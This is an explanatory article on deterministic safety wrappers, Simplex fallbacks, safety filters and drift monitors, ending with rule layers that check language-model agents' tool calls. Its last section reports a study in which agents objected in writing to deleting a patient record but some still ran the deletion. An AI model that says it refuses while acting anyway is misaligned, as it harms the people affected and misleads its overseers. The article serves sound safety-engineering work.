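# Deterministic safety wrappers and drift alarms for AI decision systems

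## What is a safety wrapper, and what does it mean to fail loudly?

A deterministic safety wrapper is a layer of fixed rules between a learned component and whatever acts on its output. A learned component, such as a network that reads X-rays or a model that scores loan applications, gets its behaviour from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in ordinary software. The wrapper can block, limit or replace the component's output, and it is deterministic because the same input always gives the same result. Engineers often pair it with a drift monitor, a program that compares incoming data with a sample of accepted past data (the reference data) and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a fixed limit.

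An invented emergency department, with an invented model and figures, shows how the parts fit together. A nurse records each arriving patient's age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, which is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. A learned component, fitted to three years of past visits, turns these readings into an urgency score from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores 70 or more goes straight to a doctor. Two rules in the wrapper can override the score. A patient with an oxygen saturation below 90% is urgent whatever the score. If a reading is missing or impossible, such as a saturation of 130%, the wrapper discards the score and shows a warning on the nurse's screen, and the nurse assigns the urgency from the printed chart that the department used before it had a model. That chart is the fallback, the simpler behaviour that takes over when the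 wrapper overrules the learned component or somebody switches that component off.

### Silent and loud failure

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, a study of outages in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, described "fail-fast" modules, which either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Each module is programmed defensively, which means it routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. When a module stops, a spare can take over, but nobody would know to replace it if it carried on with wrong results.

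*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) gives an everyday example. A program looks up its maximum number of connections in a settings file, but a developer has mistyped the entry. If the program substitutes a default of 10, everything seems fine until customers run into unexplained slowdowns, which can take days to trace. If it stops with a message naming the missing setting and the file, the developer fixes it in 30 seconds. Shore doesn't want customers to suffer crashes, so a handler at the top of the program can report the error, page an administrator and move on to the next transaction. A system can therefore fail loudly and stay in service. It fails loudly if it signals immediately that it is outside the conditions it was validated for, and silently if it continues without that signal.

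Ordinary software fails loudly where somebody wrote a check, and quietly elsewhere. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, contrasts ordinary software, which often crashes or shows an error message, with learned systems, which often do neither. For example, a demand-forecasting model just starts to make wildly inaccurate predictions. This contrast slightly overstates the difference, because the chapter also describes quiet failures that didn't need a learned component. At Facebook, a fault occasionally gave valid files a size of zero, and entries went missing from a database. In 1999 the software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook the vibration of its unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines.

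The check is harder to write for a learned component. A programmer can test for a missing setting because the program's specification requires it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), puts the lack of such a specification first among the problems of learned perception. The model is learned from examples, so nobody has written down the limits of what it can do reliably.

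### Why the answer comes back confident

The arithmetic makes things worse. A typical classifier computes one score fₖ(x) for each class k and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(x))

The confidences always add up to 1 across the classes the model knows, with nothing left over for "none of these". An animal classifier shown a picture of a sofa therefore still labels it as an animal.

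*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks puts nearly all its confidence on one class when almost any input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the score of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The gap between the top score and the rest then grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns this growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical weights in a region. A cut-off on the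 model's own confidence therefore cannot catch these inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to pictures because pixel values have a ceiling, whereas laboratory values typed into a form have one only if somebody programs it. But tests on pictures also found high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on test images of the same kind and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, with a mean confidence of 0.46 on images of noise. Hein and colleagues also tried penalising confidence on noise images during training. This reduced the 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that look much more like the training data. The CIFAR-100 result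 is more worrying for a deployed system, which probably meets unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data more often than it meets noise.

Overconfidence may not be the general rule. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight datasets, predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The finding concerns high-dimensional inputs such as images and may not apply to a model that uses five readings per patient. If it did, a patient unlike anyone in the training records would get roughly the score of an average arrival. This would be a smaller error than false certainty, but it would also come without warning and would be just as dangerous for a very sick patient.

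### The wrapper judges one decision at a time

A model's own output is poor evidence of whether it has failed, so the check has to come from elsewhere. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, a guide to engineering practice, recommends a verifier that shares no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model, so that one fault cannot disable both. The guide also allows the verifier to be a second, smaller model. Here, "safety wrapper" covers only written rules, because a second model's limits would also come from examples and nobody could read them off, even if the model were perfectly repeatable. The literature has many other names for much the same thing, including safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. Ferreira and colleagues use "safety monitor", which is easy to confuse with a drift monitor, for a component that checks whether specific safety properties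 hold, triggers a corrective action if they do not, and is kept simple so that it is reliable.

The engineering tradition behind safety wrappers began in factories whose operators were afraid to update their software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that turned down a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had brought down the whole process. They proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex new one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and found it in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's sophisticated normal controller should keep it within the range that a second controller,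 derived from the much older 747, can stabilise. The complex part need not be software. In another of Sha's examples, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. More recently, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses a learned component as the untrusted controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority without making the controller itself fully verifiable.

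How much a wrapper can guarantee depends on what its rules can check. Sha's clearest example is sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a simple check goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, formally verified program sorts the list instead. The combination is provably correct whatever the fast program does. No such check can confirm from a patient's readings that 34 is the right urgency score. Someone with internal bleeding and a normal oxygen saturation passes both of the emergency department's rules, so the wrapper's coverage, the share of the model's dangerous errors that it catches and makes harmless, is well short of complete.

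Ferreira and colleagues describe the same limit in robotics. A rule that keeps a factory robot from hitting people is easy to write, because a laser measures the distance to any obstacle and the robot's braking distance is known. A rule for a car's emergency brake is harder to write, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser alone cannot tell the two apart. A brake that stopped the car for everything would be safe but nearly useless. Telling pedestrians from vehicles takes a learned component, so the rule would depend on the kind of component it was supposed to guard.

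### The drift monitor judges a stream of cases

An 84-year-old with a fever is an ordinary patient, and no sensible rule would stop the model from scoring one. But if a large nursing home opens nearby and the share of patients over 80 doubles within a month, the model will be scoring a population it was not fitted to. No single record can reveal this change, so detecting it requires comparing many recent patients with many earlier ones.

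*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which brought the phrase into machine learning, uses statistical tests to make this comparison. Its starting point is that well-designed software warns of unexpected inputs, while learned systems tend to fail silently. Let p be the distribution behind the training data and q the distribution behind the live data. The monitor tests the hypothesis p(x) = q(x) on a sample from each and raises an alarm when the samples make it implausible. The paper's aims were to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, identify the examples that typify it, and give some guidance on whether it does harm. In its experiments on images, running the test on the classifier's own outputs gave the best results overall. This is compatible with the finding of Hein and colleagues, because confidence scores that are useless as a warning about one input can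 still be informative as a pattern over hundreds. Failing loudly also has a slightly different meaning here, since Gray's module stops, whereas this monitor only warns and somebody has to decide what to do next.

A drift monitor looks at the whole stream, so it cannot judge individual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether any given sample is out of the ordinary, and that with only one example the task becomes anomaly detection. A drift monitor also doesn't help with mistakes on ordinary cases. Ferreira and colleagues point out that even the best image classifiers get some familiar inputs wrong (the leader on the ImageNet benchmark was right about 91% of the time when they wrote), and such errors occur without any drift. The wrapper has to catch these errors, and it can catch only those its rules cover.

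The two layers overlap in one way, since the wrapper's checks can also help detect drift. SE-ML recommends logging every check and tracking how often outputs fail, because a pattern of failures can reveal a shift in the data. If the rule against impossible readings normally triggers twice a week in the emergency department and now triggers twenty times a day, somebody has probably changed a sensor or some software. Each check covers one patient, but the count of failures is a crude drift statistic, a number that measures how far live data differ from the reference data.

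### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. It sorts drift by which probability has changed between two batches of data, 1 and 2, where X is the inputs and y is the outcome the model predicts.

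Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X). In a case that Rotalinti and colleagues cite, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and a breast-screening system recalled three times as many women as before, although the model had not changed.

Target drift is a change in how often each outcome occurs (P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y)). For example, COVID-19 made pneumonia far more common than it was in the training data of models that predict it.

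Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs X and the outcome y, written P₁(y|X) ≠ P₂(y|X). If a guideline changes the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same blood result can mean "healthy" one year and "diabetic" the next. Rotalinti and colleagues also count a manufacturer's change to a model's decision threshold as concept drift. That fits the formula less well if y is the patient's true condition, since changing the model's threshold doesn't change patients or their illnesses.

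The kinds of drift overlap, because a single cause can change P(y), P(X) and P(y|X) together. Suppose that one in ten arrivals at an emergency department is urgent (y), and that 60% of urgent patients and 20% of the others have a fever (X). Then 24% of all arrivals have a fever, and the probability that a feverish patient is urgent is 0.06/0.24, or 25%. Now a walk-in clinic opens next door and takes more than half of the non-urgent patients, whether or not they have a fever, so that one arrival in five is urgent. Feverish patients rise to 28% of arrivals, and the probability that one of them is urgent rises to 0.12/0.28, or about 43%.

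Much of the machine-learning literature avoids the ambiguity by holding one factor fixed. Rabanser and colleagues write covariate shift as q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x), where only the mix of inputs changes, and label shift as q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y), where only the mix of outcomes changes. The walk-in clinic is a pure case of label shift. But staff who noticed only that the model had begun to underrate feverish patients could not tell this from a real change in what fever indicates. Rotalinti and colleagues caution that worse performance does not by itself prove concept drift.

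## How does a rule layer check and overrule a learned component?

A safety wrapper must check every output before anything acts on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial with mostly aerospace examples, treats this check as a mathematical function. The function takes the system's current state, x, and the main controller's desired action, u_des, and returns the action the system will carry out, u_act. It is designed to keep the system within its safety limits and, subject to that, to keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. The function does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace a neural network without verifying the wrapper again.

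Four ways to build such a function are common: a gate that refuses invalid inputs, fixed limits on outputs, a switch to a fallback controller, and a filter that changes an unsafe action just enough to make it safe. They differ mainly in what somebody has to verify in advance and in what the fallback must be able to do.

### Refusing invalid inputs

A gate checks each value before the learned component uses it, confirming that the value is recent and within a permitted range. Hobbs and colleagues call these "reasonableness checks" and add monitoring for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a component is still running. The emergency department's rule that rejects an oxygen saturation of 130% is a gate.

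An engineer has to verify that the ranges are right, that the check covers missing and outdated values, and that no input can bypass it. The fallback also has to work without the rejected data. If a patient's temperature is missing and the fallback is a printed chart, the chart helps only if the nurse can take the temperature again or the chart covers patients with no reading.

The wrapper must also check data from its own sensors before acting on it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that pulls up automatically to avoid the ground. If the navigation unit fails, the aircraft must not roll upside down and pull into the ground.

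No gate catches a wrong value that looks plausible, such as a heart rate of 60 typed instead of 160. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that learned components report "unknown" or "degraded" when their assumptions fail, which would give later checks more information. But a component that is confidently wrong may not send such a report.

### Limiting outputs

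Engineers call a fixed limit on an output a clamp. If the output must lie between −1 and 1, the rule is

u_act = max(−1, min(1, u_des))

so a request for 0.4 passes unchanged and a request for 3 becomes 1. A smooth version such as tanh(u) approaches the limits gradually, at the price of slightly altering permitted values as well (0.4 becomes 0.38).

A clamp needs no separate fallback because it replaces an out-of-range output with the limit. The engineer therefore has to verify that the limit is harmless in every state where the clamp might apply it. A ceiling on a pump's hourly dose of morphine can meet this requirement, but a ceiling on a car's throttle cannot, because a setting that is harmless on an empty road is disastrous two metres from a wall.

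One remedy is to let the limit depend on the state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a small wheeled rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to walls and obstacles. When an obstacle enters the outermost of three zones around the rover, the wrapper limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s. The limit drops to 1 m/s if the obstacle enters the middle zone, and the rover stops if it enters the innermost zone.

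### Switching to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, which began as a way to update factory software safely, replaces the whole action instead of trimming it. In each cycle of the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the system to calculate the state this action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes through.
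4. Otherwise the fallback takes control immediately.

A monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep respecting the limits forever. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is not in the safe set. A monitor that waited for a broken limit would act only at the moment of impact.

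The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in the safe set. If the complex controller proposes an action that would take the system out of the set, the fallback runs instead and keeps it inside. The system therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the complex controller does. For this argument to hold, engineers have to verify that the fallback keeps the system inside the set with the brakes or motors it has, that the monitor and the switch work, and that the model matches the real system closely enough.

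The fallback must be ready to take over immediately from any state in the safe set, but it doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists emergency braking, a safe hover and restricted speed as possible fallbacks.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. Such a formula is quick to check but often impossible to find for a complicated system. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the proposed next state and check whether it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still. Simulation handles a changing environment better, but long predictions become sensitive to noise.

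### What a braking rule assumes

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set has a simple formula. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a time t passes between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, the car first covers a reaction distance of v·t. Full braking can therefore prevent a collision only while the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

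d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, braking takes about 14 m. A half-second delay adds 7 m, so the monitor has to trigger braking at least 21 m from the obstacle. At 100 km/h the braking distance alone is 55 m, because it grows with the square of the speed.

If the road is icy and the tyres can manage only 1 m/s², braking from 50 km/h takes about 96 m, and the monitor has to act 103 m from the obstacle. The formula still holds, but the 7 m/s² in it was an assumption about the road. A monitor that still uses that figure acts at 21 m. The car travels 7 m during the delay, has 14 m left to brake, and hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h. The software has no bug and would have passed every test on a dry road.

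If the rule assumed braking at 1 m/s² all year, this danger would disappear, but the car would brake for anything within 103 m even in summer, which would make it useless in a city. A lower speed limit on icy days would work better. To stop within 21 m on ice, including the delay, the car must go no faster than about 21 km/h. The wrapper would then have to detect ice, and the ice sensor would need its own gate.

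The rover's speed limits contain the same kind of assumption. Its designers found them by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth corridor floor, so a different floor would require new tests. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. One remedy is to verify the wrapper against a range of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, but the wrapper then has to intervene earlier as the range widens.

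### Changing an action as little as possible

A switch between two controllers can be rough. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and the discomfort of passengers in a car that only ever intervenes by braking as hard as it can. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action nearest to the one the controller proposed:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to aᵢ(x)·u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i

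The filter recalculates aᵢ and bᵢ from the current state. Engineers also use the word "shield" for a mechanism that rejects or modifies individual actions, especially while a system is learning by trial and error.

The car shows how the filter works. Leaving the reaction time aside, let h be the margin between the distance to the obstacle and the braking distance on a dry road, h = d − v²/14. If the car accelerates at u, this margin shrinks at a rate of v(1 + u/7). A common kind of constraint lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large and not at all when it reaches zero. For example, the filter could require that it never shrink faster than its own size per second, which gives u ≤ 7(h/v − 1). Suppose a learned controller at 50 km/h asks for an acceleration of 3 m/s²:

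| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Acceleration after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 26 m | 3 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 30 m | 16 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 11 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 6 m | −3.9 m/s² |
| 14 m | almost 0 | −6.9 m/s² |

A simple switch would let the full 3 m/s² through until shortly before the last possible moment and then brake at 7 m/s².

Engineers have to verify that obeying the constraints keeps the system in the safe set, and that every state in that set has at least one available action that obeys them all. In the example, full braking is always such an action except on ice, where the constraint can require an acceleration of −7 m/s² from a car that can reach only −1 m/s². The filter needs no separate fallback controller, but its computer must be fast enough to find a safe action in time.

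The filter also needs a measure of how close two actions are. Accelerations and urgency scores have an obvious one, so a rule could raise an urgency score of 34 to exactly 70. A choice between "admit" and "send home" has no intermediate option, so the filter can only block or replace the action. The designs can also be combined. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests restricting single actions for local violations and handing over to the safe controller when the problem is more severe.

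### Switching back

Once the fallback has restored safety, the complex controller can resume. If it resumes as soon as the danger condition clears, it may push the system back to the boundary, and control can then alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. One remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Another is latching, which keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as that a fixed time has passed or a person has approved the switch.

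*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* demonstrates hysteresis on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that must be balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The designers calculated a matrix P such that a simple linear controller can recover the rod from any state with xᵀPx < 1. A neural network balances the rod until xᵀPx reaches 1. The linear controller then takes over until xᵀPx falls below 0.1. In one demonstration, somebody pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability, the linear controller brought it back, and the network resumed control.

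The demonstration departs from the theory in one respect, because its monitor checks the present state instead of the predicted next one. A single bad command could in principle carry the rod beyond recovery between two checks. The designers acknowledged this risk but accepted it because computing time was short, the calculated region was cautious, and no such failure occurred in their experiments. To test the region, they simulated starts from many points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The controller recovered the rod every time, although they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

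The rover uses a latch, so after a stop in the innermost zone it stays where it is until a person acknowledges the stop. This works because a stationary rover is safe, but an aircraft cannot wait for a person's acknowledgement.

### A wrapper around a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16 fighter aircraft have carried since autumn 2014, is a Simplex wrapper around a human pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

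In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 (about 5,200 m to 2,400 m) in under ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice warned "altitude, altitude", and the instructor in another aircraft called three times over the radio, but the student could not hear them. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Warnings alone would not have prevented a crash, so the rescue depended on a system that could take control. This one case shows that the design can work but not how often it does, and it involved a human pilot rather than a learned component.

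The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions came third. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and it must tell the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection.

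The designers had to find out how late a recovery should begin. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers then measured the "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available doesn't count as a nuisance. For low-level flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

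Other machines need a different balance between false alarms and missed hazards. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors can reopen when nobody is there with little harm, but must reopen when someone is standing between them.

### Keeping the wrapper out of the model's reach

A correct rule can't protect the system if the learned component can stop it from running. Neural networks usually run on large software frameworks under an operating system such as Linux, where timing varies and attackers have many possible entry points. The pendulum and the rover therefore use a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines and controls which memory, processors and devices each can use. The network runs in one virtual machine, and the monitor and the fallback run in another. Only the second machine can drive the motors, so the network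 can only send suggestions. On the pendulum, the monitor also checks that each suggestion arrives on time.

On the pendulum, the safety check, which calculates a stability index, took less than 0.4 microseconds. The round trip to the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control cycle. A slightly larger network could have missed the deadline, and the fallback would then have taken control.

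The designers tested the rover in a corridor course about 20 m long. It stopped in time when driven straight at an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the wrapper triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack, an outside command doubled the network's usual maximum speed of 1 m/s. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. However, the speed limits slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

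These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. The designers concede that their attack might not count as a proper cyber-attack. Isolation also limits hardware sharing. Every sensor has to belong to one virtual machine or the other, and the rover's safety side needed two processor cores to itself.

### When nobody can verify the fallback

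For many systems a verified fallback is hard to come by. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that there is no direct method for constructing one when the system's equations are nonlinear. They let the fallback be unverified as well, even another neural network, and check its plans while the system is running:

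1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that is safe to continue forever, such as standing still.
3. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe from start to finish, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

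The decision module has to simulate more than the next state, because a moving vehicle has inertia and the next state can look fine when it is already too late to brake. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans. Showing that the system is safe therefore means verifying the decision module and the model it uses for its simulations, rather than the controllers.

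A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem therefore covers a property called transparency. The main controller keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe way out, the fallback always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

Black-Box Simplex was tested only in simulations. In one, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach points on the opposite side, and the module rejected a new plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7. In another simulation, collision-avoidance neural networks originally designed for pairs of aircraft let two of three F-16s pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

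Half a foot is enough only if the model is exact. Mehmood and colleagues also showed how the module can allow for sensor noise and disturbances by calculating every state the system might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple dynamics. The calculation is harder for aircraft. Their simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one F-16, so for fifteen on a single processor it would run less than four times faster than real time. Since the aircraft choose a new strategy every two seconds, the module could look only about seven seconds ahead in each cycle. If it needed longer, the aircraft would stay safe but follow old plans more often than necessary.

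### Do wrappers make systems timid?

Critics of wrappers object that rules built for the worst case will stop a system for harmless reasons so often that it becomes useless or somebody disables the rules. The rover's designers faced this problem and kept its side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the effect in a driving simulator. They started from an earlier wrapper, Perception Simplex, which uses a simple geometric method to find obstacles in LiDAR data. This method is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. If the learned driver misses such an obstacle, the wrapper brings the car to a full stop.

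The researchers imitated missed detections by recording the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected driver crashed in all ten runs, and Perception Simplex prevented every crash. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the unprotected driver finished all ten runs but Perception Simplex finished only one. It had no information about lanes, so it braked for the obstacle in the other nine.

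The designers reply that a wrapper can be less conservative without being less safe. In a simulation with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and so stay much closer to their direct routes. Bansal and colleagues get a similar result by letting the wrapper and the learned component exchange information.

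In one approach, before overriding an unsafe plan, the wrapper sends the learned planner the constraint that the plan broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the wrapper brakes. In a second simulator, whose planner could accept such constraints, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane.

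In the other direction, the wrapper uses the learned component's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. In the neighbouring-lane test, this raised completed runs from one in ten to seven in ten, with no collisions. The runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected driver. The researchers did not test the two directions together in one complete system, and their guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

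A wrapper that uses the lane estimate no longer consists only of fixed rules applied to trustworthy measurements. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane estimate is correct and lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They rule out using any output that obstacle detection relies on, because one fault could then disable both layers. They also argue that a car with wrong lane estimates is dangerous anyway, and that every Simplex design assumes that some parts, such as the brakes, work.

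This comparison with the brakes is not entirely convincing. If lane detection fails, Perception Simplex still stops for an obstacle straight ahead, whereas the new wrapper may place that obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. The researchers' formulas show the difference. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous command, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the wrapper. If both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous command is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new wrapper. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the probability is 50% with Perception Simplex, 70% with the new wrapper and 90% with no wrapper.

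Bansal and colleagues treat such double failures as outside the guarantee of either design. How much they matter depends on how often the two detectors fail together. In the test system, one neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Heavy snow could hide the lane markings and an obstacle at the same time.

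## Can fixed rules guard a system built on a language model?

A language model is a learned component that produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software tools, so that some of its text can send an email, change a database record or make a payment. Engineers who build a wrapper for a car can bound a physical quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, and calculate which states a fallback can still recover from. A conversation has no comparable quantity, and nobody has equations that predict what a customer or an agent will write next. A wrapper around an agent therefore checks the structured parts of each action, such as the tool, amount, recipient or dose.

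### A refund, from request to verdict

In an invented example, an online shop's agent answers customers' messages. A customer writes that a lamp she bought six weeks ago arrived broken. The agent cannot pay her directly and can only submit a typed request, which is a form whose fields each accept one kind of value. This request contains the refund tool, order 4417, €240, the card ending 0921 and the reason "damaged". A program then applies the shop's rules to the request in a fixed order.

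| Rule | Facts the program uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use this tool | Shop's list of permitted tools | Pass |
| Refunds never exceed the price paid | Order record: €240 paid, nothing refunded so far | Pass |
| Money goes back to the card that paid | Order record: card ending 0921 | Pass |
| The order is at most 30 days old, or the goods are damaged | Order record: 42 days; request: "damaged" | Pass |
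| A person approves refunds over €200 | Request: €240 | Refer to a person |

The request waits for an employee. A refund of €150 would have gone through immediately, and a request to pay a different card would have failed. To apply the second rule, the program must keep a record of earlier refunds, because checking each request in isolation would allow two full refunds for the same lamp.

Published systems work similarly. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For the shop's last rule, the event is a refund request, the condition is an amount over €200, and the response is to ask a person. The response can also be to have the model re-examine its own action, but this leaves the decision to the model.

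*Agentao* (2026) writes the whole check as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments of the call, Σ for the current state of the run, and P for the policy in force. The policy puts fixed safety checks ahead of the ordinary rules, and a broad permission should not cancel a restriction on a single task.

Designers disagree about whether the system should report a problem to a person or to the agent. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the system scans the code an agent has written, pauses if it finds a call to a sensitive tool, and normally resumes only after a person approves. *Sapien* (2026) instead sends the agent a refusal so that it can correct itself, on the grounds that asking the user shifts the work of enforcement onto a human.

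### Checking calls instead of words

The shop could put its refund policy in the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" prompt, which may guide the model but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the policy.

What a model writes is also a poor guide to what it will do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents built on seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected in writing, but four of them used their tools anyway. In one recorded run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. Mistral-7B raised no objection and did nothing unsafe. A filter that looked only for refusals would have been wrong about five of the seven, which is why the check belongs at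 the tool call. These are single runs of one task with models that are now old, and merely opening the file counted as a violation, so the result doesn't give a failure rate.

A fixed check also takes little time or computation. The rule-based gate in *NOMOS* (2026) runs in microseconds and calls no model. *NOMOS* compares it with a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the entire conversation before every call that changes something. The second model made simulations 74% longer on average and added 347 model calls to 250 simulated airline conversations.

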